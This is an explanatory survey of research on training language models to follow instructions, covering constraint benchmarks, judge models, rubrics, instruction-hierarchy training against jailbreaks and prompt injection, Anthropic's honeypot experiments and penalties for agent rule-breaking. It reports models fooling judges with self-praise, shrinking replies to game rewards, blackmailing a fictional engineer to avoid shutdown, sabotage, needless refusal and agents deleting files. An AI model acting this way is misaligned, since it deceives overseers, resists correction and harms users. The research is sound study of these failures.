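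Every run in this experiment trained on all 29 IFTrain constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of the IFEval types. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score changed much less, so practising IFEval's constraints mainly helped on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues read the results as showing that a larger and more varied set of constraints helps generalization, but this experiment is weak evidence for that because every run included the 29 IFTrain types.

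Many constraints contain a number, such as the maximum number of sentences. In one run, the limits ranged from 20 to 40 sentences in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the matching range, and often better. So even within a single type of constraint, the models did not fully learn the general rule of counting sentences and stopping at the limit.

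The researchers also left out one category of IFEval constraint at a time from training. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. Removing letter-case or format constraints hardly mattered, and the model still reached 89.65. This is weak evidence that skill with letter case and format transfers from other constraints, because the starting model already met 82.9% of the letter-case constraints and 94.2% of the format ones. It met fewer of the keyword (79.3%) and length (68.6%) constraints, so it had more to learn about those.

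In a second version of the test, the user asks the model to rewrite its earlier answer to meet a constraint. The table gives IFBench scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after three kinds of training.

| Training prompts | Constraint in the first request | Constraint added later |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn only | 45.9 | 71.7 |
| Multi-turn only | 34.7 | 68.6 |
| Both | 54.8 | 72.9 |

Training on single requests carried over well to rewriting, but training only on rewriting left the model worse at single requests. Training on a mixture of the two worked best for both. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which trained a model on expert-written rubrics, also found that single-turn training helped in longer conversations.

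Training a pre-trained base model and prompting it to reason before answering gave higher IFBench scores than training an assistant model from the same family. With Qwen2.5-7B, the base version scored 53.7 and the assistant version 45.9, although the assistant version did slightly better on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning, but the base models also had room for longer responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The trained Qwen base model was also of little practical use, since it scored 15.3% on primary-school maths problems.

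### Which new constraints improved

The researchers broke down the scores of the 8B Tülu 3 model before and after training on both sets of constraints. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the original failures that training removed.

| Category | Benchmark | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter case | IFEval | 82.9 | 92.0 | 53% |
| Format | IFEval | 94.2 | 99.2 | 86% |
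| Keywords | IFEval | 79.3 | 95.4 | 78% |
| Length | IFEval | 68.6 | 89.3 | 66% |
| Counting | IFBench | 45.3 | 53.1 | 14% |
| Format | IFBench | 35.2 | 64.3 | 45% |
| Words | IFBench | 7.0 | 48.1 | 44% |
| Sentences | IFBench | 13.3 | 36.7 | 27% |

Training removed about 59% of the model's failures on IFEval, which tests the kinds of constraints it practiced, and 26% on IFBench, which tests transfer to others. The harder constraints in IFBench account for some of that difference. The model gained more points on IFBench (19.1) than on IFEval (11.1), but it had far more room to improve on IFBench.

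Scores on word constraints rose the most, from 7.0 to 48.1, but there are two reasons to be careful about calling this generalization. The first is that some of the test constraints closely resemble the training ones. The published lists share one instruction, which is to put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Others are similar. The response must include a palindrome in IFTrain and at least ten in IFBench. Neighbouring words can't start with consecutive letters of the alphabet in IFTrain, or with the same letter in IFBench. At least four of the 13 word constraints in IFBench are this close to one in IFTrain, so they require some transfer, but only between similar constraints.

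The other reason is that the model may have learned to write less. A very short reply can satisfy a constraint on words without answering the request, and Yoon and colleagues found that this kind of training raised constraint satisfaction but lowered reply quality. Short replies also satisfy many constraints the model was not trained on, so writing less can raise its score on them without any new skill.

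### Evidence from other training sets

In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) used preference training instead of a reward. They took prompts with checkable constraints and had a strong model alter one constraint at a time. For example, "at most 100 words" might become "at most 150 words", which allows every reply the original allows and more, "between 80 and 200 words", which overlaps with the original, or "over 100 words", which allows none of the same replies. The model being trained then learns from pairs of replies in which one meets the instruction and the other does not.

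When the training prompts came only from IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 71.2 to 90.7 on held-out IFEval prompts and from 26.5 to 32.0 on IFBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained less on IFEval (80.6 to 88.0) but more than twice as much on IFBench (22.5 to 36.4). The altered constraints add variety beyond IFEval's 25 types, so the experiment doesn't isolate what those types teach.

Some of the smaller gains on IFBench may have little to do with training on constraints. Wei and colleagues trained two models on maths problems alone, and the models' average success rates on IFBench rose by 3.2 and 1.6 points. The drops on MathIF described earlier came from a study with different starting models and tests, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Wei and colleagues also sampled 32 replies per prompt, and the share of IFBench prompts with at least one success fell by 6.7 and 3.7 points. After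 maths training, the models therefore succeeded on fewer prompts, but did so more reliably.

Instead of training on more constraints, developers could teach a model a procedure for checking them. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* trains a model to write a draft, review it against the constraint and revise it if it finds a violation. Each training prompt contains one constraint, drawn from only three IFEval types. The starting model never completed this procedure when told to, while the trained model did so in 92% of its responses. Accuracy improved on the three trained types. In principle the procedure applies to any constraint, but it helps only if the model notices its violations, and the paper suggests that models may detect some kinds better than others.

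### Constraints that apply to part of an answer

All the constraints so far apply to the whole reply, but a user may want one section of a report in German and a table in another. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark and a training set for instructions of this kind. Each task gives a topic and an outline and asks the model to draft the document. Each constraint applies to a single section, so a program checks a keyword count only in that section. Programs check the language, letter case, emojis, keywords and headings. Another model judges whether each section covers the required content, and the reward includes these content requirements.

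Goldstein and colleagues also wrote tasks without an outline, in which every constraint applies to the whole reply. These were harder for most models. GPT-5.5 averaged 96 out of 100 on the tasks with sections and 71 on those without, and Kimi K3 averaged 95 and 84. The difference remained for all but one model among tasks with ten constraints or fewer. Their generator doesn't check whether a task's constraints conflict, so some of the whole-reply tasks may contain conflicting constraints.

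They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on either IFTrain or their own set, LIFT-Train. Training ran to step 390, and the table gives the scores at step 180. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are the rubric-based benchmarks described in the previous section.

| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
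| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set mostly improved the benchmark that resembles it. LIFT-Train added 39.9 points on LIFT-Bench and 0.8 on IFBench. IFTrain added 16 points on IFBench and 2.8 on LIFT-Bench. LIFT-Train's gains on the last two benchmarks are under one point, too small to mean much for one model.

Goldstein and colleagues consider IFBench a familiar test for a model trained on IFTrain, because they think IFTrain imitates IFBench's constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues use the same two datasets to demonstrate generalization. The 16-point gain is transfer if "new" means a constraint type absent from training, but it looks much more like practice on similar tasks if "new" means a different kind of writing task with different demands.

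The model trained on IFTrain also wrote shorter replies as training went on, with the median falling from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, when the reward had reached its maximum, and to 18 by step 390. At step 180, more than a quarter of its replies scored at least 0.8 out of 1 with fewer than 30 words. No reply from the model trained on LIFT-Train did this, and its median reply stayed above 380 words. Training on a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, which looks more like IFTrain, didn't cause the collapse in length either. Goldstein and colleagues attribute this to the content requirements, since a nearly empty reply fails most of them. LIFT-Train's topics also differ from IFTrain's, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

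Transfer was stronger when only the scope of the constraints changed. Qwen3-32B started at 60.4 on whole-reply tasks and 69.1 on tasks with sections.

| Training tasks | Whole-reply score | Section score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.4 | 69.1 |
| Sections only | 80.5 | – |
| Whole reply only | – | 79.8 |
| Both | 89.6 | 91.9 |

Training only on section tasks gave the model about 69% of the improvement on whole-reply tasks that it got from the combined set. Training only on whole-reply tasks gave it about 47% of the combined set's improvement on section tasks. But the same generator wrote both kinds of task, with the same types of constraint, and the same judge scored them. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can apply familiar constraints to a different stretch of text, not whether it can follow unfamiliar ones.

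### Have newer models closed the gap?

The best scores on IFBench are now far above those of 2025. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. The top score has barely moved since May, when Ai2, which released the benchmark, reported Grok 4.20 in the lead with 82.9%.

Differences in how developers train their models are a more likely explanation for the ranking than general ability. Scores in Ai2's list clustered by developer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%, while three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, had the same score as Gemini 3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' overall index.

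Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says in Ai2's post that most laboratories concentrate on coding and tool use and put little training into complex instruction-following, which helps explain why IFBench had not saturated. If so, the high scores would be good evidence of transfer. Published recipes make it less certain that laboratories train so little on instruction-following. IFTrain has been public since 2025, along with the test constraints and the code that checks them, and the Olmo 3 developers trained on IFTrain's constraints. *Rufus-Air* describes 14,000 training prompts with two to six checkable constraints each. A large model expanded a handwritten pool of constraints and wrote the verifiers, and the developers tracked the IFBench score during training. NVIDIA reported 83.13% for Nemotron-Cascade 2, which had a training stage for instructions. That is about as high as the leading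 score on Artificial Analysis' page.

None of this proves that a developer trained on the test constraints, and training on a wide range of similar ones is a legitimate way to teach instruction following. But a score of 83% no longer shows how well a model follows constraints unlike those it was trained on. IFBench now has the same weakness IFEval had when IFBench replaced it.

### From the answer to the actions

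The biggest jump would be from output constraints to path constraints, for example from a word limit to a ban on reverting the user's edits. No study published by late 2026 appears to have trained a model on output constraints and then tested whether it follows rules about its actions. The closest is Wei and colleagues' test of IFTrain-trained models on ReasonIF, which gives instructions about the reasoning before the answer. The gains carried over only partly into responses that were both correct and compliant. Reasoning is also text, and writing it in capitals has little in common with asking permission before deleting a file.

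Training on path constraints can transfer to new ones. *AgentLTL* (2026) used GRPO to reward agents for correct answers and for following required procedures when they call tools. On its full benchmark, compliance rose by 21.3 points and accuracy by 43.8, and both improved on procedures whose structure did not appear in the training data. The trained model still failed on procedures that combined nested loops with branches.

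## What about instructions that no program can check?

A program can count the words in a condolence letter, but it can't tell whether the letter is tactful. Many of the instructions that matter most to users and companies are judged constraints like this. Developers can use another model as the verifier, although the model being trained may learn to fool it. Or they can train only on constraints that a program can check and rely on the model learning to follow judged constraints too. Transfer from some checkable constraints to others was only partial, so it isn't clear that this training would help at all with judged ones.

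### Code for some constraints and a judge for the rest

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, split the checking between a program and a judge model. The program checks length, format and keywords. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, reads the reply and decides about everything else, such as style and content. The reward is the average of two scores:

$$R = \frac{H + S}{2}$$

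*H* is 1 if the reply meets every constraint that the program checks, and *S* is 1 if the judge finds that it meets all the others. A reply with the right length but the wrong tone therefore earns 0.5.

The researchers started with 25,000 existing requests and their answers. They asked a model which constraints each answer already satisfied, then added those constraints to the request, which makes impossible combinations rare. After filtering, about 22,000 prompts remained, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Roughly 78% of the constraints were judged rather than checked by a program.

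Before training, Peng and colleagues tested the checkers on pairs of replies, one of which followed the instruction better. (Their test is also called IFBench, but it is unrelated to Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark.) When the worse reply broke a constraint that code can check, code picked the better reply 60.6% of the time and the judge, QwQ-32B, did so 31.5% of the time. When it broke a constraint that needs a judge, code was right 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Most of these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scoring probably counts a tie as a failure. Even so, the judge was unreliable on the constraints that only it could check.

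They then trained the 8B Tülu 3 model with different checkers, starting from the checkpoint after instruction fine-tuning. The table shows the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint on IFEval and CFBench, and the score on the last turn of Multi-IF, a test of three-turn conversations. Unlike IFEval, CFBench also contains judged constraints.

| Checker during training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
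|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code, plus QwQ-32B for judged constraints | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for judged constraints, no check on the rest | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code, plus Qwen2.5-72B for judged constraints | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Rewarding only the constraints that code can check left the model 4 points lower on CFBench than before training. The prompts still contained judged constraints, but the model lost no reward by ignoring them. This is evidence against the idea that training on checkable constraints is enough to teach the others. Transfer in the opposite direction looked better, since rewarding only the judged constraints raised the IFEval score by 7.8 points. But most of the constraints in the data were judged ones, so that run also had more to learn from.

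Training with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge gave lower scores on all three tests than training with QwQ-32B, which is smaller but reasons at length before answering. Peng and colleagues suggest that checking every judged constraint in one pass requires step-by-step reasoning.

When the reward came only from the judge, it rose faster and further during training than when it came only from code. Peng and colleagues suspect that a judge is easier to fit or hack. Training with both code and the judge produced the best IFEval score, so a higher reward did not mean a better model.

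The training did not seem to make the replies lose content. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a chat test, rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas constraint-only training had lowered another Tülu 3 model's score by about 12 points. But this model started much lower than the other because it had not been through preference training. A reasoning model given the same training as this one slipped from 16.6 to 15.5.

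A judge is also slow. QwQ-32B took about 180 seconds on eight processors to compute each batch of rewards, which was 80% of the time for a training step. Peng and colleagues trained a 7B model on 130,000 of its judgments to replace it. The smaller model took about 120 seconds per batch on one processor, but training with it produced an IFEval score of 80.0, compared with 84.5 for training with QwQ-32B.

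### Checklists for open-ended requests

A judge may find a long request easier to assess in small pieces. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, uses rubrics, which are checklists of yes-or-no questions. For a request about hiking trails, the questions include whether the reply recommends five to eight hikes, whether it lists them from shortest to longest, and whether it replaces two trails from an earlier answer. A judge can answer each question by reading the reply, though some would be hard to check with a program.

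Experts can't write a checklist for every training prompt. He and colleagues therefore trained Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's models, on thousands of expert-written checklists and had it write the checklists for the reinforcement learning prompts. They compared its checklists with experts' on other prompts using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and superfluous items. The training raised the score from 0.639 to 0.790.

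They also trained the judge. Expert annotators judged whether each reply met each criterion and explained why. A copy of Llama 4 Maverick was first trained to imitate about 5,000 of these assessments, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more prompts, with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the annotators'. This second stage is ordinary RLVR, because a program can check whether two yes-or-no verdicts match. The judge's F1 agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after imitation and 0.728 after reinforcement learning, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723.

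The model being trained gets a reward of 1 only if the judge answers yes to every question, so one mistaken "no" removes the whole reward. Suppose a rubric has seven questions and the judge is right 95% of the time on each, independently. A flawless reply then has a 30% chance of getting no reward, and a reply that fails one question has about a 4% chance of getting the full reward. These errors matter more if the model can cause them than if they are random.

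In early runs, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which misled the judge into passing them. He and colleagues then added two questions to every rubric: whether the reply is free of odd additions such as lengthy self-evaluation, and whether its last sentence is complete. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but their evidence is a comparison of sample replies, and the questions target tricks they had already noticed.

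Training raised Llama 4 Maverick's average on AdvancedIF from 51.4 to 58.1, with the largest gain, from 42.4 to 51.5, in following system prompts. Its score rose from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations from another group, and from 89.9 to 90.0 on IFEval. Writers from the same contractor wrote both the training prompts and the AdvancedIF prompts, so the smaller gain on MultiChallenge is probably a better guide to how far the skill extends. The benchmark's judge is o3-mini, which was not the judge in training, so a trick that fooled only the training judge would not raise the score.

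He and colleagues also tried setting the reward to the share of questions that a reply passed. This averaged 53.6, well below all-or-nothing scoring. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had found the share slightly better for checkable constraints. An equal mixture of the two rewards reportedly averaged 55.7, but its scores in the three categories average 52.8. He and colleagues suggest that partial credit may add noise, because the judge makes mistakes on individual questions.

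### A judge that learns from the instructions themselves

Both methods rely on labels from people or from a stronger model. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) instead get labels from the model being trained. The model answers a request with one constraint, then with two, and so on up to five. If the third constraint is "adopt a persuasive tone", the reply to the three-constraint prompt should be more persuasive than the reply to the two-constraint prompt. They label the three-constraint reply as satisfying that constraint and the two-constraint reply as breaking it, then train a small classifier on such pairs to estimate the probability that a reply satisfies a given constraint.

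The reward for a reply to a prompt with *k* constraints is

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the classifier's probability for a judged constraint, and 0 or 1 from a program for a checkable one. The training data also includes maths and science questions, which earn 1 for a correct answer. GPT-4o wrote the constraints, so the method is free of outside help only in how it labels replies.

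The labels could be wrong, because a model may ignore a constraint that it has seen or satisfy one that it hasn't. To check the labels, three annotators ranked 50 sets of five replies by how well each reply followed all five constraints. Their rankings agreed closely with the number of constraints in each prompt (a rank correlation of 0.94). Training the classifier on hand-labelled data instead did not significantly improve its accuracy.

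In another test, the classifier agreed with people less well than QwQ-32B did. On replies to prompts with four constraints, its rank correlation with human rankings was 0.627, against 0.780 for QwQ-32B checking one constraint at a time. But it took 0.2 seconds instead of 25.3. Ren and colleagues compared both as judges while training a 7B reasoning model:

| Judge during training | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
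|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, one constraint at a time | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| QwQ-32B, whole instruction at once | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| Classifier | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

The slower judge still produced the best model, but only by 0.8 to 4 points. That judge also did better when it considered constraints separately, which suggests that the single pass in *VERIF* is faster but somewhat less accurate.

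The method improved scores on IFEval, CFBench and FollowBench for every model in the main comparison, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Gains on other tests were usually smaller, and one 8B reasoning model lost half a point out of ten on WritingBench, which measures writing quality. The classifier learned to recognize persuasive replies from examples written by the starting model, so it may be less reliable when reinforcement learning produces replies unlike those examples. Removing the code checks and using the classifier to judge everything lowered all five benchmark scores that Ren and colleagues report for the comparison, by 1.7 to 6.9 points.

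### Training on conflicts between instructions

Other researchers avoid judges and train the model on rules that a program can check, then test it on rules that no program can check. They study which instructions a model should follow when instructions from different sources conflict. For example, a user may ask for something that the company running the service has forbidden. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed settling such conflicts with an order of priority called an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's current order puts the system message from the model's provider first, then the developer who builds an application on the model, then the user, and finally text that tools return, such as a web page. Attackers exploit the lower levels by writing prompts that get the model to break its rules (jailbreaks) or by hiding commands in a web page (prompt injection).

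Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a dataset from OpenAI, define the order precisely. Let *B<sub>i−1</sub>* be the set of replies that all the higher-ranking instructions allow, and *C<sub>i</sub>* the set that the next instruction allows. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if the two sets share any reply} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, the developer requires the word "kiwi", and the user asks for plain prose. Only JSON replies that contain "kiwi" satisfy the first two instructions. None of these is plain prose, so the model should ignore the user's request. If the user instead asks for a reply under 50 words, the model should follow all three instructions.

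The dataset has four kinds of task:

| Kind | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single constraint | Keep one of 19 types of rule | Include the word "kiwi" |
| Multiple constraints | Keep two to six rules at once | Write JSON, include "kiwi" and never reveal a PIN |
| Input-conditioned | Find something in a message and report it in a fixed form | Give the latest city as "city=Rome" |
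| Anti-overrefusal | Answer a harmless request that looks forbidden | Reveal a password that the system message says is not confidential |

A language model wrote each task as a template containing the high-priority rule, a gap for the low-priority message and a Python grader. It also wrote sample replies that should pass or fail, and the researchers kept a task only if the grader scored these replies correctly. The grader depends only on the high-priority rule, so it stays valid whatever the low-priority message contains.

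During training, a separate attacker model is given the rule and writes a message meant to make the model being trained break it. The attacker submits the message to a tool, which runs it against the current version of that model and returns the grader's result. The attacker revises its message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, and the grader's scores supply the reward. The attacker's parameters never change, but its attacks get harder because it tests them against a model that keeps improving. Guo and colleagues mixed in a few ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to protect the model's other abilities.

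The rules are deliberately easy to follow. If a rule involved counting, an attacker could make the model count thousands of words, and a failure would then reflect poor counting rather than confusion about authority. The model also gets no reward for satisfying the user's conflicting request, so it never gains by breaking the higher-ranking rule.

### What the training carried over to

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, where robustness is the share of conflicts in which the model obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. Some of the benchmarks reuse the training tasks with new attacks, and others involve guarding passwords, which the model had practised. The tests with unfamiliar tasks are more informative, and another language model usually grades them.

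| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Tutor must not reveal an answer, rule set by developer | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's own test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Prompt injection and conflicts, CyberSecEval 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
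| Score for preferred response style | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The tutoring test resembles the example of telling a hint from a full answer, which no simple program can do in general. Safety policies are another case. When the researchers put a policy on harmful content in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained about as helpful. The training included no safety conversations of this kind, because the researchers had excluded tasks that Python couldn't grade.

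But the model became no better at handling conflicts between system and developer instructions. Guo and colleagues' perfect score on their own injection test also comes from a fixed set of attacks, whereas a determined attacker adapts. They therefore paid 127 people to attack the models on the training tasks, with a bounty shared among the successful attackers. Attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained model, after an average of 33 and 52 attempts per task, respectively. Screening the replies with a second model lowered the rate to 7.1%. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low but climbed steadily.

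The anti-refusal tasks turned out to be necessary. A model that refuses every request involving a password will never reveal one, and the grader for a secrecy rule can't detect when a refusal is needless.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoids needless refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without anti-overrefusal | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |

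Without these tasks, the model looked safer and more robust but was much less helpful. The same weakness let the reply "config" pass a check on repeated words. The full training may not have removed this weakness entirely, since the model's chat answers lost ground against o1's and scored lower on style. Scores on maths and science questions barely changed.

Practice with checkable rules carried over to judged ones, but the model only had to transfer what it had learned about which instruction to obey. It already knew how to give a hint instead of an answer. Peng and colleagues' run with code alone provides no evidence that the same approach would teach a model to follow judged constraints it finds difficult.

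### How much do the conflicting examples add?

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, separate the effect of conflicts from the effect of ordinary constraint training. Their dataset, VerIH, contains 7,192 prompts from Tülu 3's constraint data, with the constraint in the system message. For half of them, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's request to conflict with the constraint. For example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the user asks for a meal plan without special formatting. The original verifier still works because it checks only the system message's constraint.

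They trained with GRPO and added a hint telling the model to think about how the two messages relate and to give the system message priority. IHEval is a benchmark of such conflicts, and WildJailbreak tests whether disguised harmful requests succeed. None of the training data concerned safety. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with the hint included in every row. For WildJailbreak, the system message also contained safety rules.

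| Training | Conflicts handled correctly (IHEval) | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.1% | 99.2% |
| Constraints without conflicts | 54.0% | 58.0% | 99.6% |
| Constraints with conflicts | 63.5% | 41.3% | 97.6% |

Constraint training without any conflicts produced about 44% of the gain on IHEval and 27% of the fall in successful harmful requests. The conflicting prompts produced the rest. The defence is still weak, since two in five harmful requests succeeded. A model trained with random rewards instead of the verifier's scored 41.1% on IHEval, so the gain did not come merely from further training with the hint.

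VerIH has no adaptive attacker and no special tasks to discourage refusal. Guo and colleagues criticize it for using harder constraints and for being more prone to refusal, but Qwen3-8B refused few harmless requests after the training. Results for some other models were more mixed. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, raised its helpfulness score on TensorTrust, a test of guarding a password, from 33.3% to 71.7%. But the success rate of attacks on it also rose, from 39.5% to 57.9%.

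Training may also help newer models less. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the hint alone raised the IHEval conflict score from 71.1% to 91.0%, and training added only 1.5 points. Training helped more on WildJailbreak, where the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.2% to 24.0%.

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, argue that OpenAI's dataset, *IH-Challenge*, lacks an important kind of conflict, between two goals. They divide a task into goals, such as summarizing a paper, and constraints, such as using three bullet points. Every conflict in *IH-Challenge* involves at least one constraint. Their own dataset has 9,544 pairs of goals in which each goal treats the other as raw text. For example, the system message might ask the model to wrap the user's message in XML tags, which label text, while the user asks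 it to swap the upper and lower case of the system message. The correct reply is the user's sentence inside the tags, and a Python function computes it exactly.

Chen and colleagues trained the models with DPO on pairs of right and wrong replies, not with a reward. They tested the models on four benchmarks of unfamiliar conflicts, including ones involving application rules, tool results and messages in six languages. They divided each model's score on tasks with a conflicting instruction by its score on the same tasks without one. This ratio rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. Training on the new pairs plus part of an existing NVIDIA dataset of conflicts gave 18.0 and 10.5 points more than training on that part alone.

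These exercises look nothing like ordinary use, so the gains suggest that the models learned a general habit of treating lower-ranking text as material to work on instead of commands to obey. In a few cases, though, the models did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues read this as a sign of excessive defence and recommend adding examples without conflicts. Average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. The study did not include attackers who adapt to the trained models.

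### Teaching reasons instead of rules

Anthropic's researchers tried to shape how a model makes decisions, using scenarios in which misconduct would help it reach its goal, which they call honeypots. Earlier tests had shown that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

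Most of their experiments used supervised training, in which the model imitates good examples, rather than rewards. They compared several sets of examples:

| Training examples | Size | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining the temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Declining it and explaining the values behind the choice | about 29 million | about 3% |
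| The same kind of examples, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples differed most from the test, because in them the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks, while in the honeypots the model itself has to act, often by using tools. The advice examples still worked as well as the largest set of imitation honeypots, which closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment of misconduct. The imitation honeypots lowered the rate on the test without a comparable improvement elsewhere, much as practice on IFEval's constraints mainly helped on IFEval.

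The quality of the explanations seems to matter most. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values the company wants the model to have. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate rose to 19%. In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Neither the constitution nor the stories specifically covered the honeypot scenarios.

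They also tested whether the improvement survives reinforcement learning. After training on documents, a smaller Claude model went through reinforcement learning in environments designed to make it harmless, and it kept its advantage over a model that had not been trained on the documents. In another reinforcement learning experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat prompts containing harmful requests. Although the model didn't need the tools, it improved faster on the honeypots than it did with the plain chat prompts.

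These results concern broad misconduct and don't show whether a model would follow a particular user's wishes about tone or style. They also come from one company's tests of its own models. The comparison with *IH-Challenge* is indirect because OpenAI's training rewarded obedience to a rule in the prompt, while Anthropic's taught values that apply when no message states the rule. A developer can change a rule in the system message without retraining the model, but must anticipate the situation well enough to write the rule.

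Neither approach was tested with a reward that favours misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn to reward hack in environments that encourage it. The reinforcement learning in their persistence test rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

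## Do penalties for breaking instructions work on agents that take actions?

Penalties have sharply reduced rule-breaking by agents in small experiments, where the agent could mostly follow the rules without giving up on the task. Penalties need careful design because an agent can avoid them all by doing nothing.

An agent breaks instructions through its actions, and its result often doesn't show this. If a coding agent discards a user's edits while getting a test to pass, comparing the files before and after would at least reveal the loss. But if the agent opens a file of passwords that the user told it not to open, that comparison wouldn't show it, because the finished code looks the same.

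### Scoring each action as the agent takes it

RLVP, the method Li and Shi propose, keeps the ordinary reward for the outcome and adds a rule engine, a program that checks every action using only that action and the situation just before it. For an agent that makes phone calls, the situation might include the customer's local time and whether the agent has authenticated itself to the bank. If a rule forbids calls after 6 p.m. and the agent dials at 9 p.m., the engine subtracts a penalty λ. If the agent completes a required step, such as authentication, the engine adds a credit β.

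Under ordinary GRPO, a penalty for one forbidden command would also penalize the sensible commands in the same rollout. RLVP applies the penalty only to the text of the forbidden action. This makes the model less likely to take that action in that situation, while the outcome reward still applies to the whole rollout.

RLVP also normalizes the path scores separately, so that the outcome doesn't swamp the rarer violations. Training starts with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour. Once the agent complies reliably, the penalties and credits fade out, leaving only the outcome reward.

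### Why a penalty works when every rollout fails

On a hard task, a weak model may fail in every rollout. Li and Shi's variance formula, given in the first section, then reduces to

$$\text{Var}(R) = \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi)$$

where Φ is the path score, so the model can learn only from differences in how the rollouts behaved. Suppose that four rollouts try to fix a bug and all fail the hidden test. A destructive command costs 1 point, and running the tests earns a credit of 1. For simplicity, the table scores whole rollouts instead of single actions.

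| Rollout | Outcome | Penalty only | Advantage | Penalty and credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: edits the code and runs the tests | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | 1 | +1 |
| B: edits the code without testing it | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| C: deletes a directory | 0 | −1 | −0.75 | −1 | −1 |
| D: does nothing | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty discourages C and accounts for all the variance in the group, about 0.19. But it reinforces doing nothing as strongly as it reinforces A's careful work. Adding the credit raises A above the others and leaves D at the average.

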